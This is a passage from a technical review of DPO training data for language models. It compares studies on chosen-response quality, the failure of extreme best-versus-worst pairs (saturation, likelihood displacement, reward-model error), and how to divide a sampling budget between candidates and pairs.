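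The gains from merging suggest that a model can learn more from weaker models than a single pairing provides. But training on the combined datasets did worse than training on the best single pairing, so having more pairs (M) was not enough on its own.

*Olmo 3* provides some evidence from a larger model too. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 69.1 to 78.6, above the 75.6 scored by Qwen3-32B, the source of its chosen responses. Its PopQA score rose from 33.1 to 37.0, while Qwen3-32B scored 30.7. However, the Olmo model remained below Qwen3-32B on 13 of 17 tests, so these results show only that the source's score isn't a strict limit.

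It is even harder to argue that the accuracy of the chosen answers limits the accuracy of the model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with correct and incorrect solutions, the model improved slightly when every answer in the pairs was wrong.

In all these cases, the model could have improved by doing more often what it could already do. But in the bold-sections experiment, the model learned to write far more sections than any response in its training data contained. The formula can't explain this, because it treats each text separately. The model must have generalised from the difference between two and three sections. This shows DPO can train a model to exceed the best chosen response on a simple feature of style, but there is no comparable result for general quality.

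### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Both teams started from the same Tulu model, but their experiments differed in almost every other way. The table compares Pan and colleagues' experiment with five levels of quality and Geng and colleagues' experiment with 21 pairings of Qwen models.

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | several models and datasets | one model for all chosen responses, a smaller one for all rejected |
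| How quality varied | reward model's ranking within each prompt | size of the source model |
| Number of pairs (M) | 4,603 or 41,633 | 100,000 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 5 or 10, with length normalisation |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Training settings | the same for every dataset | tuned for each dataset |
| Main outcome | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | average of 11 benchmarks |

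The two studies' values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable, because Geng and colleagues divide the change in each response's log-probability by its length in tokens. The chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model average 709 tokens. At that length, a $\beta$ of 5 acts roughly like 0.007 in the ordinary loss, and a $\beta$ of 10 like 0.014. Geng and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the reference model was therefore about 7 to 14 times weaker than Pan and colleagues'. According to the formula, this would put the optimum even further past the chosen responses. But Geng and colleagues also used lower learning rates, so it isn't clear which models moved further in practice.

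The choice of outcome measure explains part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues also tested their models on general knowledge, instruction-following, truthfulness and school mathematics. For the UltraFeedback models, the average of those four scores shows a different pattern from the win rate.

| Change in the pairs | Change in reward | Win rate | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
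| Chosen response improves from low to best | 3.97 | +10.7 | +2.9 |
| Rejected response worsens from high to worst | 5.32 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

Per unit of reward, the chosen response mattered about five times as much as the rejected one for the win rate, but less than twice as much for the other tests. This is possibly because a reward model and AlpacaEval's judge give high scores to similar qualities, so choosing responses by reward raises the win rate most. The pattern didn't hold on Open Assistant 2, where the same change to the chosen response raised the four-test average by 2.4 points and the same change to the rejected one raised it by 0.3.

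Geng and colleagues' results also depend on the benchmark. Training the Tulu model on pairs in which a 3B Qwen model's response was chosen over a 1.5B model's, instead of 1.5B over 0.5B, raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 20.3 points but its average across 11 tests by only 4.1. A study that relies on AlpacaEval 2 will tend to find larger effects of response quality.

Fixed training settings could also make a weak dataset look less useful than it is, if language models get worse when trained for too long, as the student does in Geng and colleagues' proof. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset avoids this problem, but picking the best of several runs makes the results look somewhat better than those of a typical run.

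The two studies are hard to compare, mainly because Pan and colleagues give reward scores for their training data but not for the Tulu model's own responses, before or after training. Their results show that better chosen responses helped, but not whether any model stopped improving once its responses were as good as its data. If most of their chosen responses were no better than the Tulu model's own, the two studies could largely agree, because Geng and colleagues' gains levelled off only once the chosen responses were as good as those of the model being trained.

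That levelling off is the best argument against a ceiling within the range Geng and colleagues tested, since better chosen responses should have raised any ceiling and allowed better results. The strongest evidence for some kind of limit is that the gain was smaller than the quality difference predicted when the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This was the only source of chosen responses in the 21 pairings that was much weaker than the Tulu model, so the experiment provides little evidence of how quickly the benefit shrinks as chosen responses get worse.

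### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would use the same prompts and separately vary the quality of the chosen response and the difference in quality between the two responses. Let $c$ be the quality of the chosen response and $r$ the quality of the rejected one. Improving both responses by the same amount should have no effect if only the difference $c - r$ matters, while changing $r$ alone should have no effect if only the chosen response matters.

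Researchers could use three levels of $c$ (below, equal to and above the average of the model's own responses) and three differences at each level. They would need to repeat this grid at several values of $\beta$ and M, and test the models at several points during training. With three values of $\beta$, two values of M and three random seeds, the experiment would take 162 runs. Geng and colleagues report that DPO on 100,000 pairs takes 4 to 6 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model on one server with H100 chips. If M were 10,000 in half the runs and 100,000 in the others, training would take about 450 server-hours, not counting the time needed to write the responses and test the models.

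The lowest-quality responses would have to come partly from weaker models, so the model in training could learn to recognise the sources by their style. Curci and colleagues show that balancing style over the whole dataset isn't enough. Suppose the chosen responses use bullet points in 80% of mathematics answers and 20% of programming answers, while the rejected ones do the reverse. With equal numbers of both topics, bullet points don't predict whether a response was chosen overall, but they predict it with 80% accuracy within each topic. Every source should therefore supply both chosen and rejected responses within each topic.

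The evaluation should include several benchmarks and a check for unwanted behaviours such as sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled during DPO. The rate was higher after training only on pairs from two fixed models than after training only on judged pairs.

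Most importantly, a judge that played no part in building the data should compare the trained model with the sources of the chosen responses on new prompts. If the chosen responses limit what the model can learn, the trained model should not win anywhere in the grid. If Geng and colleagues are right, it should win even where the chosen responses are no better than the model's own responses before training, provided that the rejected responses are sufficiently worse.

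## Why the most extreme pairs can stop helping

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, best-versus-worst pairing did worse once N went well past 20, apparently because of the worst candidate. The training signal may fade too soon, or the worst responses may differ from the best in ways that have little to do with quality. Training may also make good responses less probable along with bad ones, or the reward model may misjudge the responses it scores lowest. Most of the evidence on these explanations comes from small samples, so it applies only indirectly to pairs drawn from hundreds of candidates.

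### A training signal that fades

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to saturation. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, as $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$. If the scores for a prompt have standard deviation $s$, the gap between the best and worst of $N$ candidates grows roughly as $2s\sqrt{2 \log N}$. The loss flattens as the gap widens, so its gradient shrinks. They conclude that the model learns less from pairs with a wide gap and overfits to statistical outliers.

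The argument mistakenly uses the reward model's scores. The DPO loss contains implicit rewards instead, so a pair chosen from 400 candidates begins with the same weight as a pair chosen from five.

Even if DPO used the reward model's scores, they would be too close together to cause saturation. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sampled five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with ArmoRM, the reward model in Xiao and colleagues' main experiments. The best response scored only 0.02 higher than the worst on average. If the scores were normally distributed, the gap would be about 0.05 at N = 400. With these gaps, the formula gives weights of 0.495 and 0.487.

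A better version of the argument is that extreme pairs are easy to tell apart. The model then widens the implicit reward margin quickly, and the pair's weight falls early in training. *PairIT* (2026), which is about designing molecules, contains a formal version. Let $G$ be an upper limit on the gradient of any response's log-probability, and $\Delta$ the difference in quality between the two responses. The gradient for one pair then satisfies

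$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}}\| \;\le\; 2\beta G\, e^{-m_\theta} \;\le\; 2\beta G\, e^{-a\Delta}$$

The second step assumes that the implicit margin $m_\theta$ is at least $a\Delta$ for some positive constant $a$. This is false at the start of training, and whether it becomes true later is an empirical question.

The training-loss curves suggest that shrinking weights may explain why the most extreme pairs can stop helping. Xiao and colleagues found that the loss reached lower values as N rose from 5 to 400. The loss depends only on the implicit margins, so these must have grown overall, and the weights must have shrunk. But the loss also falls when a model learns its pairs well. Shrinking weights would do harm only if the model learned to avoid terrible answers and the training signal then became too weak to teach it what separates good answers from ordinary ones.

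Two results count against this explanation, though neither is conclusive. First, weights fade sooner when $\beta$ is higher. Xiao and colleagues used the same learning rate for both models but a $\beta$ of 0.1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 0.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so saturation should have affected the Mistral model more. Instead, the decline was clearer in the Llama model. Second, narrowing the gap by using a less extreme chosen response did not help. At N = 400, with the worst candidate as the rejected response, it gave a slightly lower win rate than using the best candidate as the chosen response.

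Overfitting and saturation call for opposite remedies. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) attributes overfitting to one-sided labels, and cites earlier work in which pairs with wide reward margins did best with a high $\beta$. A high $\beta$ limits how far the model moves, but it would make saturation worse. A reward model's labels are just as one-sided at N = 5 as at N = 200, so one-sided labels alone don't explain why overfitting would be worse at N = 200.

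### Differences that have little to do with quality

The worst of 200 responses may be cut off, repetitive or off-topic. A pair with such a response mainly teaches the model to avoid a failure it rarely produces. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, for example, using gibberish as the rejected response added little for all but the smallest student model.

Huang and Goyal propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

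$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if one response is much better than the other but otherwise similar to it.

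ArmoRM's margins are narrow, so the numerator is close to $r_\Delta/4$. The edit distance usually makes up most of the denominator, so DCRM is roughly the reward margin per edited token. If the reward model's scores were widely spread, the numerator would level off near 0.5, and DCRM would mostly favour pairs of similar responses.

DCRM gives a reason to avoid the worst candidate. Suppose the chosen response is the best of 200 and scores are normally distributed. The worst candidate then gives a reward margin about 16% wider than a response two standard deviations below the mean. If the worst candidate is also more than about 16% further from the chosen response, as a broken text could easily be, the less extreme response has the higher DCRM.

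Huang and Goyal used DCRM in a selection rule called best-of-$N^2$ pairing, which picks the pair with the highest DCRM from all possible pairs of candidates. They trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The candidates, five from each source (N = 5), came from the model itself, from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, or from two other models that each supplied one response in every pair. The table compares the length-controlled win rates of models trained on pairs with the widest reward margin and on pairs with the highest DCRM. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so the figures aren't comparable with those from other studies.

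| Trained model | Its own responses | Mistral's responses | Two other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.36% → 22.41% | 15.49% → 17.42% | 16.20% → 16.82% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.80% → 24.77% | 19.43% → 21.73% | 21.72% → 24.53% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 27.03% → 28.08% | 22.96% → 26.71% | 24.41% → 26.14% |

Selecting pairs by DCRM gave a higher win rate in all nine comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. Many of the individual differences could be chance, but their consistent direction is good evidence that the widest margin isn't always the best choice, even among five candidates. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's own responses, selecting by DCRM reduced the reward margin by 15%, but it also reduced the edit distance by 18% and almost halved the difference in log-probability.

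The reward margin is still essential. When Huang and Goyal ignored it and took the most similar pair, Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate was only 14.81%. It isn't clear which measure of distance matters, because leaving out the edit distance raised the model's win rate to 24.04%.

To see what the models were learning, they also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. In best-versus-worst pairs of Llama-2-7B-Chat's own responses, only 42% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality, such as correctness. The others concerned features such as tone or layout, or favoured the rejected response. After training, the model's new answers differed from its old ones in much the same ways as the chosen responses had differed from the rejected ones. But selecting pairs by DCRM barely changed the 42% figure, so a larger share of useful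 differences can't explain all of DCRM's benefit.

When Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to prefer human solutions to its own on school mathematics problems, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The human solutions contained more digits, and the trained model tended to write repetitive, nonsensical calculations.

### Good responses that lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the chosen responses become less probable on average even though the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but it can also move to much worse ones. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more probable.

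Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because the two responses are so similar. A language model represents each token as a vector, and training on this pair moves the model in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes most of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, so the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

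For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that represent the text up to each token. With $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ for the embeddings at position $k$ of the chosen and rejected responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2$$

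"Unintentional Unalignment" compares models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different range of CHES scores. Chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more probability as scores rose. The edit distance between the chosen and rejected responses did not predict this loss.

The effect can be severe in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and trained models to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall.

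These findings weaken the case that extreme pairs cause displacement, because the best and worst of 200 responses should be less similar than most pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other papers that attribute displacement to similar responses. This kind of displacement could help explain why Xiao and colleagues got poor results when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, but not why they also got poor results when the rejected response was the worst candidate.

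A long rejected response could cause displacement even when it is much worse than the preferred one. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the CHES score. In the simplest case, where all the embeddings are the same unit vector, the score is $T_w(T_l - T_w)$, with $T_w$ and $T_l$ the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens. This could affect the most extreme pairs if the worst candidates tend to be long and rambling.

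Displacement can also occur when the rejected response is already very improbable. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose a model chooses between four continuations of a text. Lowering the probability of one continuation raises the raw scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The table shows the effect of an update of the same size on a probable continuation and an improbable one.

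| Continuation | Before | After pushing down A | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 59.4% | 79.9% |
| B | 20% | 28.0% | 13.9% |
| C | 9.9% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Pushing down D frees almost no probability for the other continuations, unlike pushing down A. Yet A still gains about ten percentage points, nearly all from B and C. If B is the start of a good answer, pushing down D therefore makes that answer less likely.

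In DPO, the push towards the chosen response cancels this effect if both responses are single tokens following the same text. In longer responses, the preceding words soon differ, so only one of the two pushes acts directly in most positions. Because the model uses the same parameters for every text, the side effects can also affect the chosen response and unrelated ones.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured these side effects in a model with 410 million parameters. After DPO, log-probabilities had fallen by 11.9 for chosen responses, 26.4 for rejected ones and 27.6 for unrelated ones, while those of the most probable outputs had risen by 5.9. They then reduced the push against a rejected response once its tokens had become very improbable. With this change, log-probabilities rose by about 1.2 for chosen responses and fell by 1.4 to 3.9 for unrelated ones.

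Mouiche and Bahi trained on their data five or six times, and Xiao and colleagues only once, so displacement was probably milder in Xiao and colleagues' models. The remedy also slowed the fading of the weights in seven of eight settings, so its success doesn't show whether displacement or saturation was the bigger problem.

It is unclear whether the worst of 200 responses is improbable enough to cause strong squeezing. The model wrote it, so most of its tokens were plausible choices, and the thesis reports weaker squeezing with on-policy responses. But a few improbable tokens may be enough. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens with very low probability. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies a form of reinforcement learning, describes a wrong attempt that began with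 improbable tokens and continued into a long stretch of nonsense. Such responses can dominate the gradient, and they would also tend to get the lowest reward scores.

In contrast, Cai and colleagues found that student models did better when the rejected responses were less probable under the reference model. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the correlation was −0.97 across the sources they tried. All of these responses were attempts at a programming task, so they may not have been improbable enough for squeezing to matter. The implicit margins and log-probabilities that Cai and colleagues tracked during training did not explain why rejected responses from smaller models worked better than those from the students themselves.

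Displacement doesn't always reduce performance either. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test prompts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a loss that reduces displacement and makes performance degrade less under excessive training. In a test on one model and one dataset, however, the new loss was only competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

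### Mistakes in the reward model

When a developer picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of 200 responses, they also tend to pick ones that the reward model badly misjudges. But ordinary noise is not enough to explain the decline. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the expected difference in true quality between the two selected responses still grows, from 1.6 standard deviations with 5 responses to 3.9 with 200.

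Rare but large scoring errors are more dangerous. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, whether best-of-N selection finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of draws. The same applies to errors among the lowest scores. If 1% of a model's responses are good but get a terrible score, perhaps because of unusual formatting, the chance that a prompt's N candidates include at least one of them is 4.9% at N = 5 and 87% at N = 200.

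Ordinary tests of reward models could miss this problem, because such responses would appear in only 2% of random pairs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a related point, that a reward model can rank pairs without error and still give scores far from the true ones.

Errors also matter more when the model being trained is already good. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a reward model that only labels responses good or bad. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are good, $f_p$ the share of bad ones that it labels good, and $f_n$ the share of good ones that it labels bad. For large N, the probability that the selected response really is good approaches

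$$\frac{p(1-f_n)}{p(1-f_n) + (1-p)f_p}$$

In this setting, more candidates make the chosen response better up to a limit, not worse. The same reasoning applies to the rejected response, which is really a good one with probability

$$\frac{p f_n}{p f_n + (1-p)(1-f_p)}$$

With both error rates at 10%, this is 3% if a fifth of the model's responses are good and 31% if four fifths are. The decline that Xiao and colleagues found was most pronounced in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had the highest win rate of their four models before DPO. That fits this account, although one model is weak evidence.

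Most research on such errors concerns selecting the best response to show a user. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes earlier work in which true quality rises with N to a single peak and then falls. Proposed remedies make selection less greedy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that each N has a best selection strength when the reward model is imperfect. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues for pessimistic selection, which guards against overestimated scores.

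Xiao and colleagues' results show little sign of this problem among the highest scores, where choosing the best of 400 responses worked about as well as choosing one that scored two standard deviations above the mean. The errors would therefore have to be mainly among the lowest scores.

Reward-model error may contribute to the decline, but it probably isn't the main cause. When the chosen response was the best of 400, replacing a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean with the worst candidate did about a third as much harm as replacing it with one two standard deviations above the mean. If harm is proportional to the number of good responses wrongly rejected, then roughly a third of the worst candidates would have to be as good as those two standard deviations above the mean. That seems too many, especially since Pace and colleagues found that labels became more accurate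 up to N = 64.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A long, broken response is easy to recognise, differs from a good answer in many irrelevant ways, and may contain very improbable tokens. More than one of these properties could explain why the most extreme pairs can stop helping. The table lists a test for each explanation, using pairs made from the best and worst of 200 responses.

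| Explanation | Test | Result if it is right | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Lower $\beta$, so that the weights fade more slowly | The win rate recovers | No recovery, since the model can move even further on the same pairs |
| Irrelevant differences | Replace broken and off-topic rejected responses with coherent ones that have similar scores and probabilities | The win rate recovers | The win rate stays low |
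| Displacement | Compare the log-probabilities of chosen responses after training with the worst candidate and with one two standard deviations below the mean | They fall much further with the worst candidate | They change by similar amounts |
| Reward-model error | Score the rejected responses with a second, independent reward model | Many get average or high scores | Nearly all get low scores |

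The test for reward-model error requires only a second score for one rejected response per prompt, with no training. The test for displacement could use models that Xiao and colleagues have already trained. Testing for irrelevant differences would take the most work, because a developer would have to find coherent responses that match the broken ones in score and probability.

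## How to divide a budget between candidates and pairs

The 12.8 million responses needed for N = 200 on the UltraFeedback prompts could instead provide five candidates for each of 2.56 million prompts, giving 40 times as many preference pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) offers the fullest theory of this choice. It recommends more candidates per prompt (a larger N) when labels are scarce, and more pairs (a larger M) when labels are cheap. But the paper derives and tests this rule for reward models, not for language models trained with DPO, and its advice for scarce labels depends on what counts as one label.

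### What a reward model learns from the best of N

The theory assumes that a true reward ranks all responses to a prompt without ties, and that whoever picks the best candidate never makes a mistake. It therefore does not account for the wrong labels that a wide gap helps avoid or the scoring errors that a large sample can expose.

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a sampled response is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. The probability that $y$ is the best of N candidates is then

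$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The probability that $y$ is the best of N candidates is the probability that no candidate is better than $y$, minus the probability that all of them are worse. Suppose a model can write only four responses, A, B, C and D, ranked from best to worst and equally likely. The probability that A is the best candidate rises from 44% at N = 2 to 76% at N = 5 and 99.7% at N = 20.

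To get an exact formula for the learned reward, Pukdee and colleagues first analyse a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh sample, independent of the candidates. With unlimited data, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss then learns

$$\hat r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the sampling model writes $y$. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N candidates, the probability of being the worst replaces $P_{\text{base}}$. In both cases better responses get higher scores, so with unlimited data the reward model ranks everything correctly at any N. The choice of N matters because data are limited.

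In the usual pipeline, both responses come from the same candidates, so the better one is always preferred and the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. If the scores have an upper limit, the learned margins approach those of the simplified case as N grows. However, the proof shows this only for pairs like those in the training data. With best-versus-worst pairing and a large N, nearly all of those pairs compare the very best response with the very worst, so the result is a poor guide to how the reward model ranks the responses in between.

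### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

In the simplified case, the learned margin between two responses is

$$\hat r(y) - \hat r(y') = N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a bounded term}$$

so it grows linearly with N. In the example, the margin between A and B is 0.34 at N = 2, 1.31 at N = 5 and 5.75 at N = 20. A reward model trained on limited data gets every score slightly wrong, but an error reverses the order of two responses only if it is larger than the margin between them. Wide margins therefore make the ranking easier to learn.

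Each extra candidate adds about 0.29 to the margin between A and B, but 0.69 to the margin between C and D, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. This kind of data therefore separates poor responses faster than good ones. When the rejected response is the worst of N, the margins grow fastest at both ends of the ranking.

The drawback of a large N is that some comparisons almost disappear from the data. The table shows how often each pair would occur in the example under the two practical methods, excluding pairs of identical responses.

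| Pair | N = 2 | Best versus worst, N = 5 | Best versus worst, N = 20 | Best versus random, N = 5 | Best versus random, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 16.7% | 55.9% | 99.4% | 26.1% | 33.2% |
| A and C | 16.7% | 17.6% | 0.3% | 26.1% | 33.2% |
| B and D | 16.7% | 17.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| A and B | 16.7% | 2.9% | under 0.001% | 26.1% | 33.2% |
| B and C | 16.7% | 2.9% | under 0.001% | 9.7% | 0.1% |
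| C and D | 16.7% | 2.9% | under 0.001% | 2.2% | under 0.001% |
| Connectivity | 1 | 0.37 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Connectivity, in the last row, measures how well the training comparisons cover the ones that matter at test time. The idea comes from the same team's earlier paper, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). Let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the scores that a reward function $f$ gives to two responses. Then

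$$\lambda = \inf_{f,\,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

If $\lambda$ is tiny, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree badly on the test pairs. The values in the table are for the case where all six comparisons matter equally and the reward function can give the four responses any scores.

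Connectivity eventually shrinks by about a quarter with each extra candidate under best-versus-worst pairing, but it levels off at one half under best-versus-random pairing because every response still appears alongside A. The general theorem, which covers the simplified case with an independent rejected response, allows for both patterns because its lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with N, while its upper bound contains a term that doesn't shrink.

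A connectivity of one half overstates how useful the best-versus-random data are at N = 20. In those pairs, A beats both C and D every time, which shows that both are worse than A but not which of them is better. Only a direct comparison of C with D would show that, and fewer than one pair in a million makes that comparison. A real reward model can partly make up for the missing comparisons with what it learns from other prompts.

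### The rule and what counts as a label

Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr_{\text{test}}\left(\left|\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}\right| \ge k + \frac{c}{N}\right) - \frac{D\, C_M}{N^2 k^2 \lambda}\right]$$

Here $c$ and $D$ are constants, and $C_M$ reflects how hard the reward is to learn from $M$ pairs, which falls as $M$ grows. The subtracted term is the penalty for limited data. Raising $N$ reduces this penalty through the factor $N^2$ but increases it if the connectivity $\lambda$ falls. For example, if $\lambda$ fell by a quarter with each extra candidate, $N^2\lambda$ would be largest at $N = 7$.

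With few pairs, the penalty is large, so generating more candidates to reduce it is worthwhile. With many pairs, the penalty is already small, and a developer gets more from the same computation by collecting further pairs. This argument is only about using computation efficiently. The penalty vanishes at any fixed N once there are enough pairs, so the bound doesn't imply that a small N eventually gives a more accurate reward model.

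The bound isn't precise enough to calculate the best N. $C_M$ includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest score the reward model may give, and the learned scores have to grow with N, so $C_M$ also depends on N.

The advice to use a larger N when labels are scarce treats picking the best of N candidates as a single label. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best candidate, since every other candidate has to lose once, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues argue that picking the best adds little work because a tournament needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds, which is 4 for 16 candidates. An annotator may be able to pick the best of 16 images at a glance, as the paper suggests, but would have to read all 16 answers to a question.

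### Tests on reward models

The synthetic test used the same 16 random vectors as prompts and responses. A small neural network turned each vector into an embedding, and the true reward was the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the response's. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From M = 8,192 upwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at M = 131,072 it was up to 10 percentage points ahead of N = 8.

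These conditions favour a small N. With only 16 prompts, 8,192 pairs means 512 per prompt, more than the 120 different comparisons that 16 responses allow. Language-model datasets, by contrast, often have one pair per prompt. The test also weighted all comparisons equally, including those between two poor responses, which almost never appear in data from a large N.

The second test used UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A Skywork reward model labelled both the training and test data. The reward model being trained was a frozen copy of the Llama model with a new output layer. Larger N again helped when there were few pairs, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The table compares the resources needed for these two datasets.

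| | M = 2,048, N = 16 | M = 8,192, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Times someone picks the best candidate | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Pairwise comparisons needed for those picks | 30,720 | 8,192 |

If picking the best of 16 responses costs no more than picking the better of two, the dataset with N = 16 is cheaper whenever a pick costs more than generating about 2.7 responses, as almost any human label would. But if annotators are paid by the comparison, the dataset with N = 2 is cheaper both to generate and to label. It is also cheaper if a reward model scores every response. Scarce labels therefore justify a larger N only when choosing among many candidates takes little extra effort.

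Small N never overtook large N on UltraFeedback, although connectivity fell as N rose. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less there because the test comparisons aren't spread evenly over all possible responses. Another possible reason is that a single trainable layer can't learn much more from extra pairs, whatever they contain. The pattern was broadly the same with responses from three other models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, though the results varied more when there were few pairs.

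Best-versus-worst pairing gave more accurate reward models than best-versus-random pairing when M was small, and about equally accurate models when M was large. So up to N = 16, leaving out comparisons with middle-ranked candidates did not visibly reduce accuracy. At N = 64, Pace and colleagues also got better reward models from best-versus-worst pairs, but half of their training data was human comparisons, which may have supplied what the synthetic pairs lacked.

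The earlier paper tests whether connectivity helps explain accuracy on real data. The team trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback comparisons.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
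| SHP (human preferences) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins but gave better results than the two safety-focused datasets, plausibly because of its high connectivity. Connectivity doesn't explain everything, though, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy. With only four datasets, a two-factor theory can also fit many different patterns.

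In a synthetic experiment, the same paper varied the quality of the rejected responses. Both very good and very bad rejected responses lowered connectivity. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is another reason to avoid both extremes, at least when training a reward model.

### Changing which responses the model samples

A developer can also widen the margins that matter without raising N. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when more of the sampled responses rank between them. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are harmful, 30% are mediocre and 60% are good. Each extra candidate adds about $\log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$ to the margin between the best harmful response and the worst good one. If 60% are mediocre and 30% are good, it adds about $\log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95$. A developer could change the mix this way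 by sampling from a different model or by filtering responses before choosing the best.

For safety, Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend sampling many flawed but not dangerous responses, since the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable answers. For reasoning, they recommend sampling many nearly correct solutions, and for general use, spreading the responses over the middle and upper part of the quality range.

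The experiments testing this used best-versus-random pairs, with N = 4 and M = 512. Each run raised or lowered the share of responses in one band of reward scores, such as around the 15th percentile for the prompt. The table gives the clearest results, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Task and data | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, PKU-SafeRLHF | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses, or fewer low-scoring ones |
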